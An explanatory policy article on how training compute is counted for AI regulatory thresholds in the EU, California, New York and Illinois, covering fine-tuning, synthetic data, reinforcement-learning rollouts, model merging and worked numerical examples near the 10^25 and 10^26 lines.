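# Counting training compute for fine-tuned, derivative and split-trained AI models

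## Why a compute threshold needs a rule for adding up

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. This total is easily confused in print with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) use a model's total training compute to decide whether it carries legal duties. If the total passes a set number of FLOP, the developer has to document the model, assess its risks or report on it. This threshold is easy to apply to a model that one company trains once, from scratch. But companies also keep training models they have already released, and other companies train those models further. The threshold alone doesn't specify which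 of these operations to add together.

### Estimating training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them as the model processes text, which reaches it in fragments called tokens. For the most common design, the dense transformer, a simple product gives a good estimate of the compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is there because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. About two are for running the model forward, and about four are for working backward to find how each parameter should change. Sparse models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula overestimates their compute if P is the full parameter count.

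The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It has less than a sixth of the larger model's parameters but took more compute, and it is above the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 FLOP while the larger model is below it. A rule based on parameter count would have ranked them the other way round. Compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which the Commission gives as a reason for using it.

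Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached. For an image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time, at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines accept any method, as long as the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30%.

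### Why lawmakers chose this number

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before there is a model to test. Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. Under the guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though training has not finished.

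American legislators wanted something similar. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether outsiders could verify it. Compute does well on advance notice, fairly well on simplicity, and less well on outside verification, because the developer usually holds the training records.

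Training compute is linked to what a model can do through scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute, data and parameters that went into it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat scaling laws as the foundation of every compute threshold but still describe the thresholds as imprecise. The European Commission likewise calls compute an imperfect proxy. It chose compute because it saw no feasible way to precisely list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose.

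The correlation between training compute and capability is strongest for models trained from scratch, with more data and more parameters. An operation used to adjust a finished model may not increase capability by the same amount as one used to train a model from scratch, but a rule that adds the two together treats them as equal.

### What happens to a model during its life

The developer first pre-trains the model on a huge and varied body of data. This run gives the model its general abilities and has traditionally taken most of the compute.

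Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined it as adjusting the weights of a trained model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the operations are technically the same as in pre-training, and only the amount, the type of data and the effect differ. In the three families of fine-tuned models they plotted, fine-tuning took less than 10% as much compute as the original training.

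Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring process rates the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some statutes list it separately from fine-tuning.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be far smaller than the teacher and belong to a different company.

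Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models into one model, for instance by averaging them. Merging uses almost no compute, although training the original models may have used a lot.

Developers can take these steps in any order and repeat them. A company can fine-tune a model that another company published, merge the result with a third company's model and distil the merged model into a small one for phones. The European Commission concedes that such techniques make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle", which is a problem for a law triggered by the training compute of "a model".

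### The thresholds now in use

The EU has two thresholds and the states share one. The duties below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the California statute, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and, for Illinois, Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

| Threshold | Where | What the model becomes | Main duties |
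|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | General-purpose AI model, if it generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | General-purpose model with systemic risk (a presumption) | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
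| 10^26 operations | California | Frontier model | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework |
| 10^26 operations | New York | Frontier model | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, also a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois | Frontier model | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, a safety framework and yearly independent audits from 2028 |

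The three states define a "large" developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York delayed enforcement of its law until January 2027. The first provisions of Illinois's law take effect the same month. In the EU, the duties have applied since August 2025, and under the guidelines the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026.

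Crossing a compute threshold has different effects in the EU and in US states. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify. At 10^25 FLOP, a provider can try to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The state definitions contain no such procedure. A foundation model (the statutes' term for a broadly trained, adaptable model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model, so a counting mistake is harder to correct later.

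The thresholds also catch very different numbers of models. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that about 20 models were above 10^25 and knew of none above 10^26. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported a handful above 10^26 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Any of these models could be the starting point for somebody else's model if its weights are public or its owner sells fine-tuning as a service.

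### Three questions for a counting rule

The first American threshold, set by President Biden's since-rescinded Executive Order 14110 of 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward that number. In their example, a developer has a model just under the threshold and wants a more capable one. If it trains a new model from scratch with more than 10^26 operations, it has to report. If it uses the extra compute to fine-tune its existing model instead, it may not have to, even if the original run and the fine-tuning together exceed the threshold.

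Anyone drafting a counting rule has to settle three things.

1. Which operations count? Pre-training obviously does. It is less obvious for fine-tuning, for the compute that generated artificial training data, or for the training of a teacher model. The EU guidelines have a list of what goes in and what stays out. The three states include the original run and any subsequent "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", in nearly identical sentences.
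2. To which model does the rule credit them? When training resumes on a finished model, one can say that the old model has grown or that a new one has begun. Under the EU guidelines, everything that a provider does after the start of the main pre-training run belongs to the same model. Work by an unconnected company gets separate treatment.
3. Which actor bears the duty? It could be whoever trained the base model, whoever changed it last, or only somebody who personally used enough compute. The EU guidelines normally leave a modifier alone unless its added compute exceeds a third of the original model's. California and New York look at how much compute the person itself used.

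A legislature can change which models it regulates by changing one of these answers, without moving the threshold. New York did so before its law had taken effect. The original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student model's own compute cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped that provision, along with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The original act would have covered a student model trained on a frontier model's outputs with 10^25 FLOP at a compute cost of $10 million, but the amended act does not.

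### One base model, one fine-tune

Suppose Firm A trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly under the states' threshold. Firm A publishes the weights. Firm B, an unrelated company, downloads them and fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a big fine-tune, about 22% of the original compute, and it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

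If a rule counts only Firm B's own operations, the total for its model is 2 × 10^25, well below the states' threshold. If the rule also counts the inherited training, Firm B's model is a frontier model. Somebody should then carry the duties, but neither firm is a good fit. Firm B made the final product but did less than a fifth of the computing. Firm A did the rest, but it never built a model above the threshold and may not know that Firm B's model exists.

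California's wording seems to cover neither firm. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trained a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 specification. Firm A used 9 × 10^25 and Firm B used 2 × 10^25, so on a plain reading, the model could be a frontier model while neither firm is a frontier developer. New York copied the definition. The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of the signed law, omits the words about what the person itself has used, which gives a regulator more room to argue that Firm B is covered.

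The result is different again under the EU AI Act. Firm A has the systemic-risk duties from the start because its base model is far above 10^25 FLOP. Firm B added less than a third of the original compute, so by the Commission's indicative test it does not become a provider. If Firm B had instead spent the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP training a general-purpose model from scratch, the Act would have presumed systemic risk and the full set of duties would have applied. SB 1047 would not have covered Firm B either, because it set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which applied only where the base model was itself covered.

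If Firm A instead does the fine-tuning itself, with the same data and the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the finished weights could be identical to Firm B's. But Firm A alone will have used 1.1 × 10^26 operations on the model, which makes it a frontier developer in California and New York, and also in Illinois under the engrossed wording.

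## Which operations enter the total

The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider close to a threshold has good reason to follow the annex when counting compute.

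### Two meanings of training compute

The annex gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating parameters, while for a systemic-risk model it means the broader cumulative compute. A provider also uses the cumulative compute to determine whether its model is a systemic-risk model. In practice, the narrow count applies to the 10^23 threshold and the broad count to the 10^25 threshold, so one model can have two correct totals.

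The broad definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. In the recital, cumulative compute covers activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). From this the European Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission thinks a complete list of what counts is infeasible because training methods are varied and change fast, so the annex gives examples and providers have to apply the general rule to everything else.

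### What goes in and what stays out

| Operations | In the cumulative total? | Reason in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that updates the parameters | Yes | Direct contribution to the parameter updates |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to find the samples it kept |
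| Training weights that the developer then merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes | None |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may look the same as any other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
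| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | None |
| Recomputing activations | No | It only saves memory |

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores another model's attempts, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out. Activations are the intermediate results of running a model forward. Training needs them again during the backward pass, and a developer short of memory can delete and recompute them. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that the total excludes these repeated operations because they replace information that would otherwise sit in memory and don't make the model more capable.

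The line between public and private synthetic data is harder to justify. A developer that collects text from the web often can't tell which parts a model wrote, so it makes sense to exclude the compute used to generate them. But a company that generated the data itself knows how much compute it used. Under the annex's wording, that company could publish its dataset and leave this compute out of its total, even though the trained model would be the same.

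*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes excluding the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data, public or private. It compares this data to text written by people, because anyone can store either kind and train another model on it later. This approach also treats a company that makes its own data the same as one that buys it. The study acknowledges that recital 111 is an obstacle, because it explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

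Discarded samples can also add a lot to the total. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If the experiment fails and the developer discards every sample, none of that compute counts. The developer therefore has to know how large each batch was and whether any of it was used to train the model. The European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), recognised that a company using someone else's data or model may not know how many samples were rejected. It would have accepted reasonable estimates if the provider documented them.

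Generating synthetic data can account for a large part of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, generating synthetic data for the language model phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of its pre-training budget. Much of that data came from a separate, stronger model, GPT-4o. Epoch calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The article also describes work that fits none of the annex's examples, such as using models to filter training data or to build entire practice environments, with tasks and marking schemes, for another model. Under the general rule, these operations seem to count because they contribute to capability, but a provider would have to make that judgement itself.

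The annex excludes the compute used to train teachers and reward models, even where a teacher's training explains most of what the student can do. If the student trains on a teacher's private outputs, the operations that produced those outputs seem to count under the rule on private synthetic data. The annex has no example for the operations a reward model uses to score attempts. I expect the general rule to include them, because the scores determine how the weights change, but a provider could argue that the exclusion for reward models also covers running them.

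When merged models share a base, its training compute can be counted twice. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model in two different ways and averages the resulting weights. The base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each fine-tune took 5 × 10^23. Adding the full training compute of both fine-tuned models gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Counting the shared base once gives 6 × 10^24. The annex requires the compute that trained the combined weights, which is most naturally the second figure, since the base run happened only once. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend counting the shared base once.

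### Estimating from chips or from architecture

The annex describes two estimation methods. With the hardware method, a provider multiplies its total chip time by the chips' peak speed and utilisation. One model in the annex took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips have different peak speeds, it uses a weighted average.

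With the architecture method, the provider counts the operations in each pass through the model. For large dense transformers, this gives a total of 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. One model in the annex was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D was about 10 trillion.

Generating text needs only the forward part of a pass, so the six becomes a two:

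C ≈ 2 × P × (tokens generated)

For a sparse model, P should be the number of parameters active on each token, as the April draft specified. The final guidelines use total parameters in the formula, but they offer the formula only for dense models. Counting the operations in each pass of a sparse model still gives a total based on its active parameters.

Both methods count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so under the hardware method, a provider that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed would report half the real total.

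Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission instead lets the provider choose the method, so in this case the choice could decide whether the model exceeds the threshold.

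Chip records capture all the computation that ran on the provider's own hardware, but it is hard to separate the operations that count from those that don't. The records also miss the computation used to generate synthetic data with another company's model. The architecture method can assign operations to each stage of training, which a list of inclusions and exclusions requires, but its simple formula leaves out some of the work on long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

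### A model slightly above the threshold

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Partway through, the developer uses a saved copy of the model to generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which it keeps private. It selects the best tenth of this text and includes it in the 12 trillion training tokens.

During reinforcement learning, the model then generates 4 trillion tokens of rollouts, or recorded attempts at tasks. The developer discards half of these tokens and updates the weights on the other 2 trillion.

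| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × (12 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^12) | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| **Cumulative total** | All four stages | **1.02 × 10^25** |
| **Parameter updates only** | Pre-training and reinforcement learning updates | **8.4 × 10^24** |

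The cumulative total is 2% above 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The narrower count is 16% below 10^25, but it is the wrong count for this threshold.

The annex doesn't mention rollouts, so counting them is an interpretation. The argument for including them is that they are private material generated by a model, and the developer trains on a selection of them, as with other synthetic data. They also clearly contribute to the model's capabilities. A provider could reply that "synthetic data generation" means producing a dataset, and that rollouts are a temporary step inside reinforcement learning. I find this reply weak because the general rule would still cover them. But the provider has an incentive to make this argument, since the total without rollouts is 9.4 × 10^24.

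Erben and colleagues would count rollouts for a different reason. They include any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed nearly all the compute. The moves were also most useful to the version of the system that had produced them, so they were not a reusable dataset.

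They treat this kind of computation as *directly contributing* to parameter updates, the phrase the Commission uses for its narrow definition. If the Commission read the phrase the same way, the narrow count would also include rollouts and would rise from 8.4 × 10^24 to 9.2 × 10^24.

Several other choices would also move this model across the line:

- If only the synthetic text that the developer kept counted, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24. The rule on discarded samples puts the model over the threshold.
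- If the developer published all 5 trillion synthetic tokens, it could leave out their generation and report 9.2 × 10^24.
- If a reward model of the same size scored every rollout and those operations counted, they would add another 0.8 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

Methods other than the EU guidelines would usually give a lower total. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation, so its total would be 9.2 × 10^24 with rollouts and 8.4 × 10^24 without them. Erben and colleagues would also arrive at 9.2 × 10^24, but they would let a provider skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. The rollouts are under 9% of the total, so the provider might not have to track them in detail.

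The example also shows why one estimate of pre-training compute isn't enough. Pre-training alone takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the 10^25 threshold. If the developer later adds the reinforcement learning to its plan, the total passes the threshold only when that stage is about 90% complete. This is why the European Commission, in its April draft, expected providers that start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute after pre-training. At the time, it believed pre-training still made up the vast majority of the compute for the most advanced models, compared with 71% in this example.

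### What the 30% margin does near the line

The April draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, the same figure the Frontier Model Forum uses. In the final guidelines, the European Commission allows a wider margin of 30% of the reported number because precise figures can be hard to get, particularly before training has finished.

If the developer in the example reports 1.02 × 10^25, the margin covers true totals from about 7.1 × 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^25. If the true total is 1.02 × 10^25, any estimate from about 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.46 × 10^25 is within the margin. For any true total between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, an estimate on either side of the threshold can be within the margin. The annex has no instruction for a provider whose uncertainty range includes the threshold.

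A developer can make an error this size in good faith. Suppose it estimates pre-training compute from its hardware and knows that it used 10,000 H100s for 21 days. Assuming 40% utilisation gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while assuming 35% gives 6.3 × 10^24 and lowers the cumulative total to 9.3 × 10^24. Both assumptions fall within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for language models.

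It is less clear whether a provider can use the margin deliberately. A provider that calculates 1.02 × 10^25 could report 8 × 10^24 on the grounds that the two are within 30% of each other. The wording, taken literally, might allow this, but the margin exists for providers that have trouble getting a precise figure, and this provider already has a better figure than the one it reports. Providers also have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so the higher calculation should be in the records if the Commission asks for them.

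The margin is larger than all the disputed items in the example combined. Synthetic data and rollouts make up about 18% of the cumulative total, so a provider could classify every operation correctly and still misjudge whether it exceeds the threshold because of a poor utilisation estimate. Rounding can also hide the result. The April draft asked for the total to two significant figures, which turns 1.02 × 10^25 into 1.0 × 10^25. That is exactly the threshold, and the presumption applies only above it.

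## Adding later training to the original run

Developers usually keep training a model's weights after release, using newer data and more reinforcement learning, and release the results as new versions, often within months. A counting rule can add the compute from each round to the original run's total, or it can treat each version as a new model with its own count. If the count restarted at zero for each version, a developer could far exceed a threshold in total compute without any single version's count exceeding it.

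### The running total in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines add the compute from each later round of training to the original run, because they treat all the provider's work after the main pre-training run starts as development of one model. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf, and it applies both before and after release.

Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. A first update takes 1.2 × 10^24 and brings the total to 9.2 × 10^24. A second takes 1 × 10^24 and brings it to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold where the AI Act presumes systemic risk, although both updates were small. The provider therefore has to keep its records of the first run for as long as it trains the model, and check the total before each update. It has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the total will pass 10^25, which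 in this case could be before the second update begins.

Giving the second update a new product name wouldn't reset the count, but a new pre-training run from scratch would. If the provider started the new run from the old weights, the old compute would still count, because the annex includes the training of any weights the developer started from.

Training for an update to a released model still happens "prior to deployment", the phrase used in recital 111, because the provider has to deploy the update as well. A provider might object that the phrase covers only training before the first release. Under that reading, however, a provider could release a weak early version and leave most of the model's training out of the total.

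The guidelines are less clear about versions that exist side by side. Suppose the provider uses the same 8 × 10^24 base to make a coding version, with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, and a medical version, with 1 × 10^24. The coding version took 9.5 × 10^24 in total and the medical version took 9 × 10^24. But if all the later training counts towards one model, that model took 1.05 × 10^25. The annex's general rule supports the two lower figures, since training the medical version contributed nothing to what the coding version can do. The lifecycle rule, taken literally, supports the higher one. A similar problem arises when old weights stay available for download after an update has taken the total over the threshold.

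### What Executive Order 14110 left open

President Biden's order had no rule for counting training compute across a model's lifecycle. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary defined them, Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the reporting duty covered "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations.

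"Trained" could refer to all the training that shaped the weights, which is the more natural reading technically because fine-tuning uses the same operations as pre-training. It could also refer only to the run that first produced the model, with fine-tuning being something a developer does to an already trained model. People in the field use the word both ways, and the order's wording doesn't make clear which meaning applied.

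The order was also unclear about what counted as "any model". If a fine-tuned version was a new model, a developer still had to decide whether to include the old model's compute in the new total or start from zero. A developer that started from zero could have fine-tuned indefinitely without reporting, as long as no single round used more than 10^26 operations.

### The counting clause in three states

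California's SB 53 includes in the total the "computing for" the original run and for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as such changes, then adds "other material modifications". New York and Illinois use almost the same wording. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, citing the Wharton School, also describes the total as cumulative, including fine-tuning and later modifications.

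The phrase "preceding foundation model" suggests that the modified model is a successor to the old one, whereas the EU treats the two as a single model. Counting the modified model as a successor doesn't change the total for a developer that repeatedly updates one model, because the successor's total includes the old compute. But it makes side-by-side versions easier to handle, because the coding version and the medical version would each have their own total, without the training that only the other received. Old weights that were below the threshold would also stay below it.

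The state clause's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning is fairly broad, and in its ordinary sense it probably covers rollouts. Counting them under the EU annex takes more argument. Synthetic data fits the state clause less well because the clause doesn't mention data generation. A developer would have to decide whether making a dataset is computing "for" the run that later uses it.

"Material" has no numerical threshold. It most likely qualifies only the last category, "other material modifications", so all fine-tuning counts, however small. A developer could reply that this phrase implies that fine-tuning has to be material too. The difference would matter to a company with many small updates and a total close to 10^26.

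The law is less clear about a company that fine-tunes another firm's model. The phrase "the developer applies" describes only the modifications, so the clause doesn't require the same company to have done the original run. On this reading, the original compute counts toward the fine-tuned model's total. Whether the company also takes on the duties depends on the separate definition of a frontier developer, which in California and New York is based on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. The original compute would count toward that definition only if downloading a model's weights were a way of using the computing power that trained them, which is a strained reading.

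This condition is easy to miss. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. That summary works for companies that train their own models from scratch, but companies that fine-tune someone else's could wrongly conclude from it that the law covers them.

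The engrossed Illinois bill leaves the condition out, which makes the meaning of "trained" much more important. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^20, which a single H100 chip could do in about three days. The result is still a frontier model, and the firm did train it in some sense. If fine-tuning counts, the firm has to publish a transparency report and report incidents, just like the company that used two million times as much compute. A court would have good reason to avoid this by limiting "trained" to the original run. But then a firm that added 4 × 10^25 operations to another company's 7 × 10^25 would also be exempt.

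| Rule | Later training by the same developer | Another firm's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU guidelines | Adds to the same model's total | Separate one-third test |
| California and New York | Counts toward a successor model, which carries the old compute | The model inherits the compute, but the firm has duties only if its own compute meets the specification |
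| Illinois (engrossed bill) | As in California | The model inherits the compute, and the firm may have duties |

The phrase "intends to use" also matters when one developer does all the training. If a company plans from the outset to pre-train with 7 × 10^25 operations and then add 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it intends to use more than 10^26 and is arguably a frontier developer once the first run begins. A company that releases the first model with no such plan and decides on the extra training six months later becomes a frontier developer only when it makes that decision. Until then, the two companies could have different duties even if their training is identical, and a regulator would need their internal compute plans to tell them apart.

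### Counting fine-tuning only above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a different approach for the federal order, in which fine-tuning would count toward the total only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They note that most leading models undergo some fine-tuning, and that people often see its effects as too limited to need oversight. Their proposal would exempt routine adjustments but still count the compute when a developer does a large part of its training under the name of fine-tuning.

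The 15% comes from a scaling law. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. In a simple scaling law, loss (L) falls as a power of training compute (C):

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

Pistillo and Villalobos treat an improvement of about 2% as statistically significant. To find how much more compute this takes, set the new loss to 98% of the old one:

0.98 = (C_new / C_old)^(−0.15)

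C_new / C_old = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% improvement therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which the proposal rounds up to 15%.

The result depends heavily on both the required improvement and the exponent. If a 1% improvement were enough, the threshold would be about 7%, and if 5% were required, it would be about 41%. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.15, a 2% improvement takes 22% more compute, and with 0.05 it takes 50% more. A 15% threshold is reasonable if one accepts these choices, but fine-tuning doesn't start to behave differently at that point.

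A more basic problem is that the scaling law describes models trained from scratch, where a developer with a larger budget can increase both the model's size and the amount of data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged and uses narrower data, so the same extra compute will probably improve general text prediction by less than the formula predicts. In this respect, the 15% line is too strict.

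In another respect it is too lenient, because a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect on capabilities, particularly in narrow tasks. One of the three model families they plotted was Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on mathematical data, but none of the fine-tuning they plotted was large enough to count under their proposal. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill, such as help with biological weapons, would care more about this kind of change than about average loss.

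They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and they call for more research. They would presumably defend the 15% line by arguing that a compute threshold was only ever meant to track general ability, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. This is a fair account of what thresholds are for, but it means the proposal offers little protection against specialised fine-tuning.

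The exemption changes the outcome for few models. Fine-tuning that adds up to 15% can take a model past 10^26 operations only if the original run used more than about 8.7 × 10^25 (10^26 divided by 1.15). For any smaller model, the proposal and a full count give the same answer. Within this narrow range, though, the exemption can keep a model below the threshold while one that used less compute exceeds it. Suppose one developer pre-trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 14%. The real total is 1.13 × 10^26, but only 9.9 × 10^25 counts, so the model stays below the threshold. If another developer pre-trains with 7 × 10^25 and adds 3.1 × 10^25, the full 1.01 × 10^26 counts and that model is above the threshold, even though the first used almost 12% more compute.

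### Two cases against 10^26

In both cases, one developer trains a general-purpose language model and later fine-tunes it. In Case A, the original run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tuning takes 4 × 10^25. In Case B, the figures are 9.5 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25.

| Counting rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Original run only | 7 × 10^25, below | 9.5 × 10^25, below |
| All later training (the three states) | 1.1 × 10^26, above | 1.05 × 10^26, above |
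| Fine-tuning only above 15% | 57% of the original, so it counts: 1.1 × 10^26, above | 10.5% of the original, so it doesn't count: 9.5 × 10^25, below |

Under Executive Order 14110, the developer could have argued for the first row in both cases. Both models were already far above the EU's 10^25 threshold after the original run, so the later training wouldn't change their status there, though the provider would still have to keep its documentation and risk assessments up to date.

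The scaling law behind the 15% proposal gives some support for treating the two cases differently, since it predicts that the extra training lowers the loss by about 6.6% in Case A and 1.5% in Case B. But a threshold is supposed to sort finished models, and the same law predicts that the two finished models' losses are within 0.7% of each other. If a total of 1.1 × 10^26 justifies a transparency report, it is hard to see why 1.05 × 10^26 doesn't, when a model trained from scratch with that amount would be covered. The states' full count is more consistent here.

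Case B also depends much more on what the developer includes. Suppose its later training is reinforcement learning, and 60% of those operations generate rollouts. If the developer leaves out the rollouts, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Leaving out the same share in Case A gives 8.6 × 10^25, which is also below. The two models are 5% and 10% above the threshold, well within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in estimates for its own thresholds.

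As with Firm A and Firm B, if a second, unconnected company does the fine-tuning in either case, the result is a frontier model, but California and New York have no frontier developer to hold responsible.

### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In the United States, the threshold itself came into dispute in late 2026. A 2025 federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used the same 10^26 threshold as the states. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The Trump administration later set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models by executive order, which Mondaq reports left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

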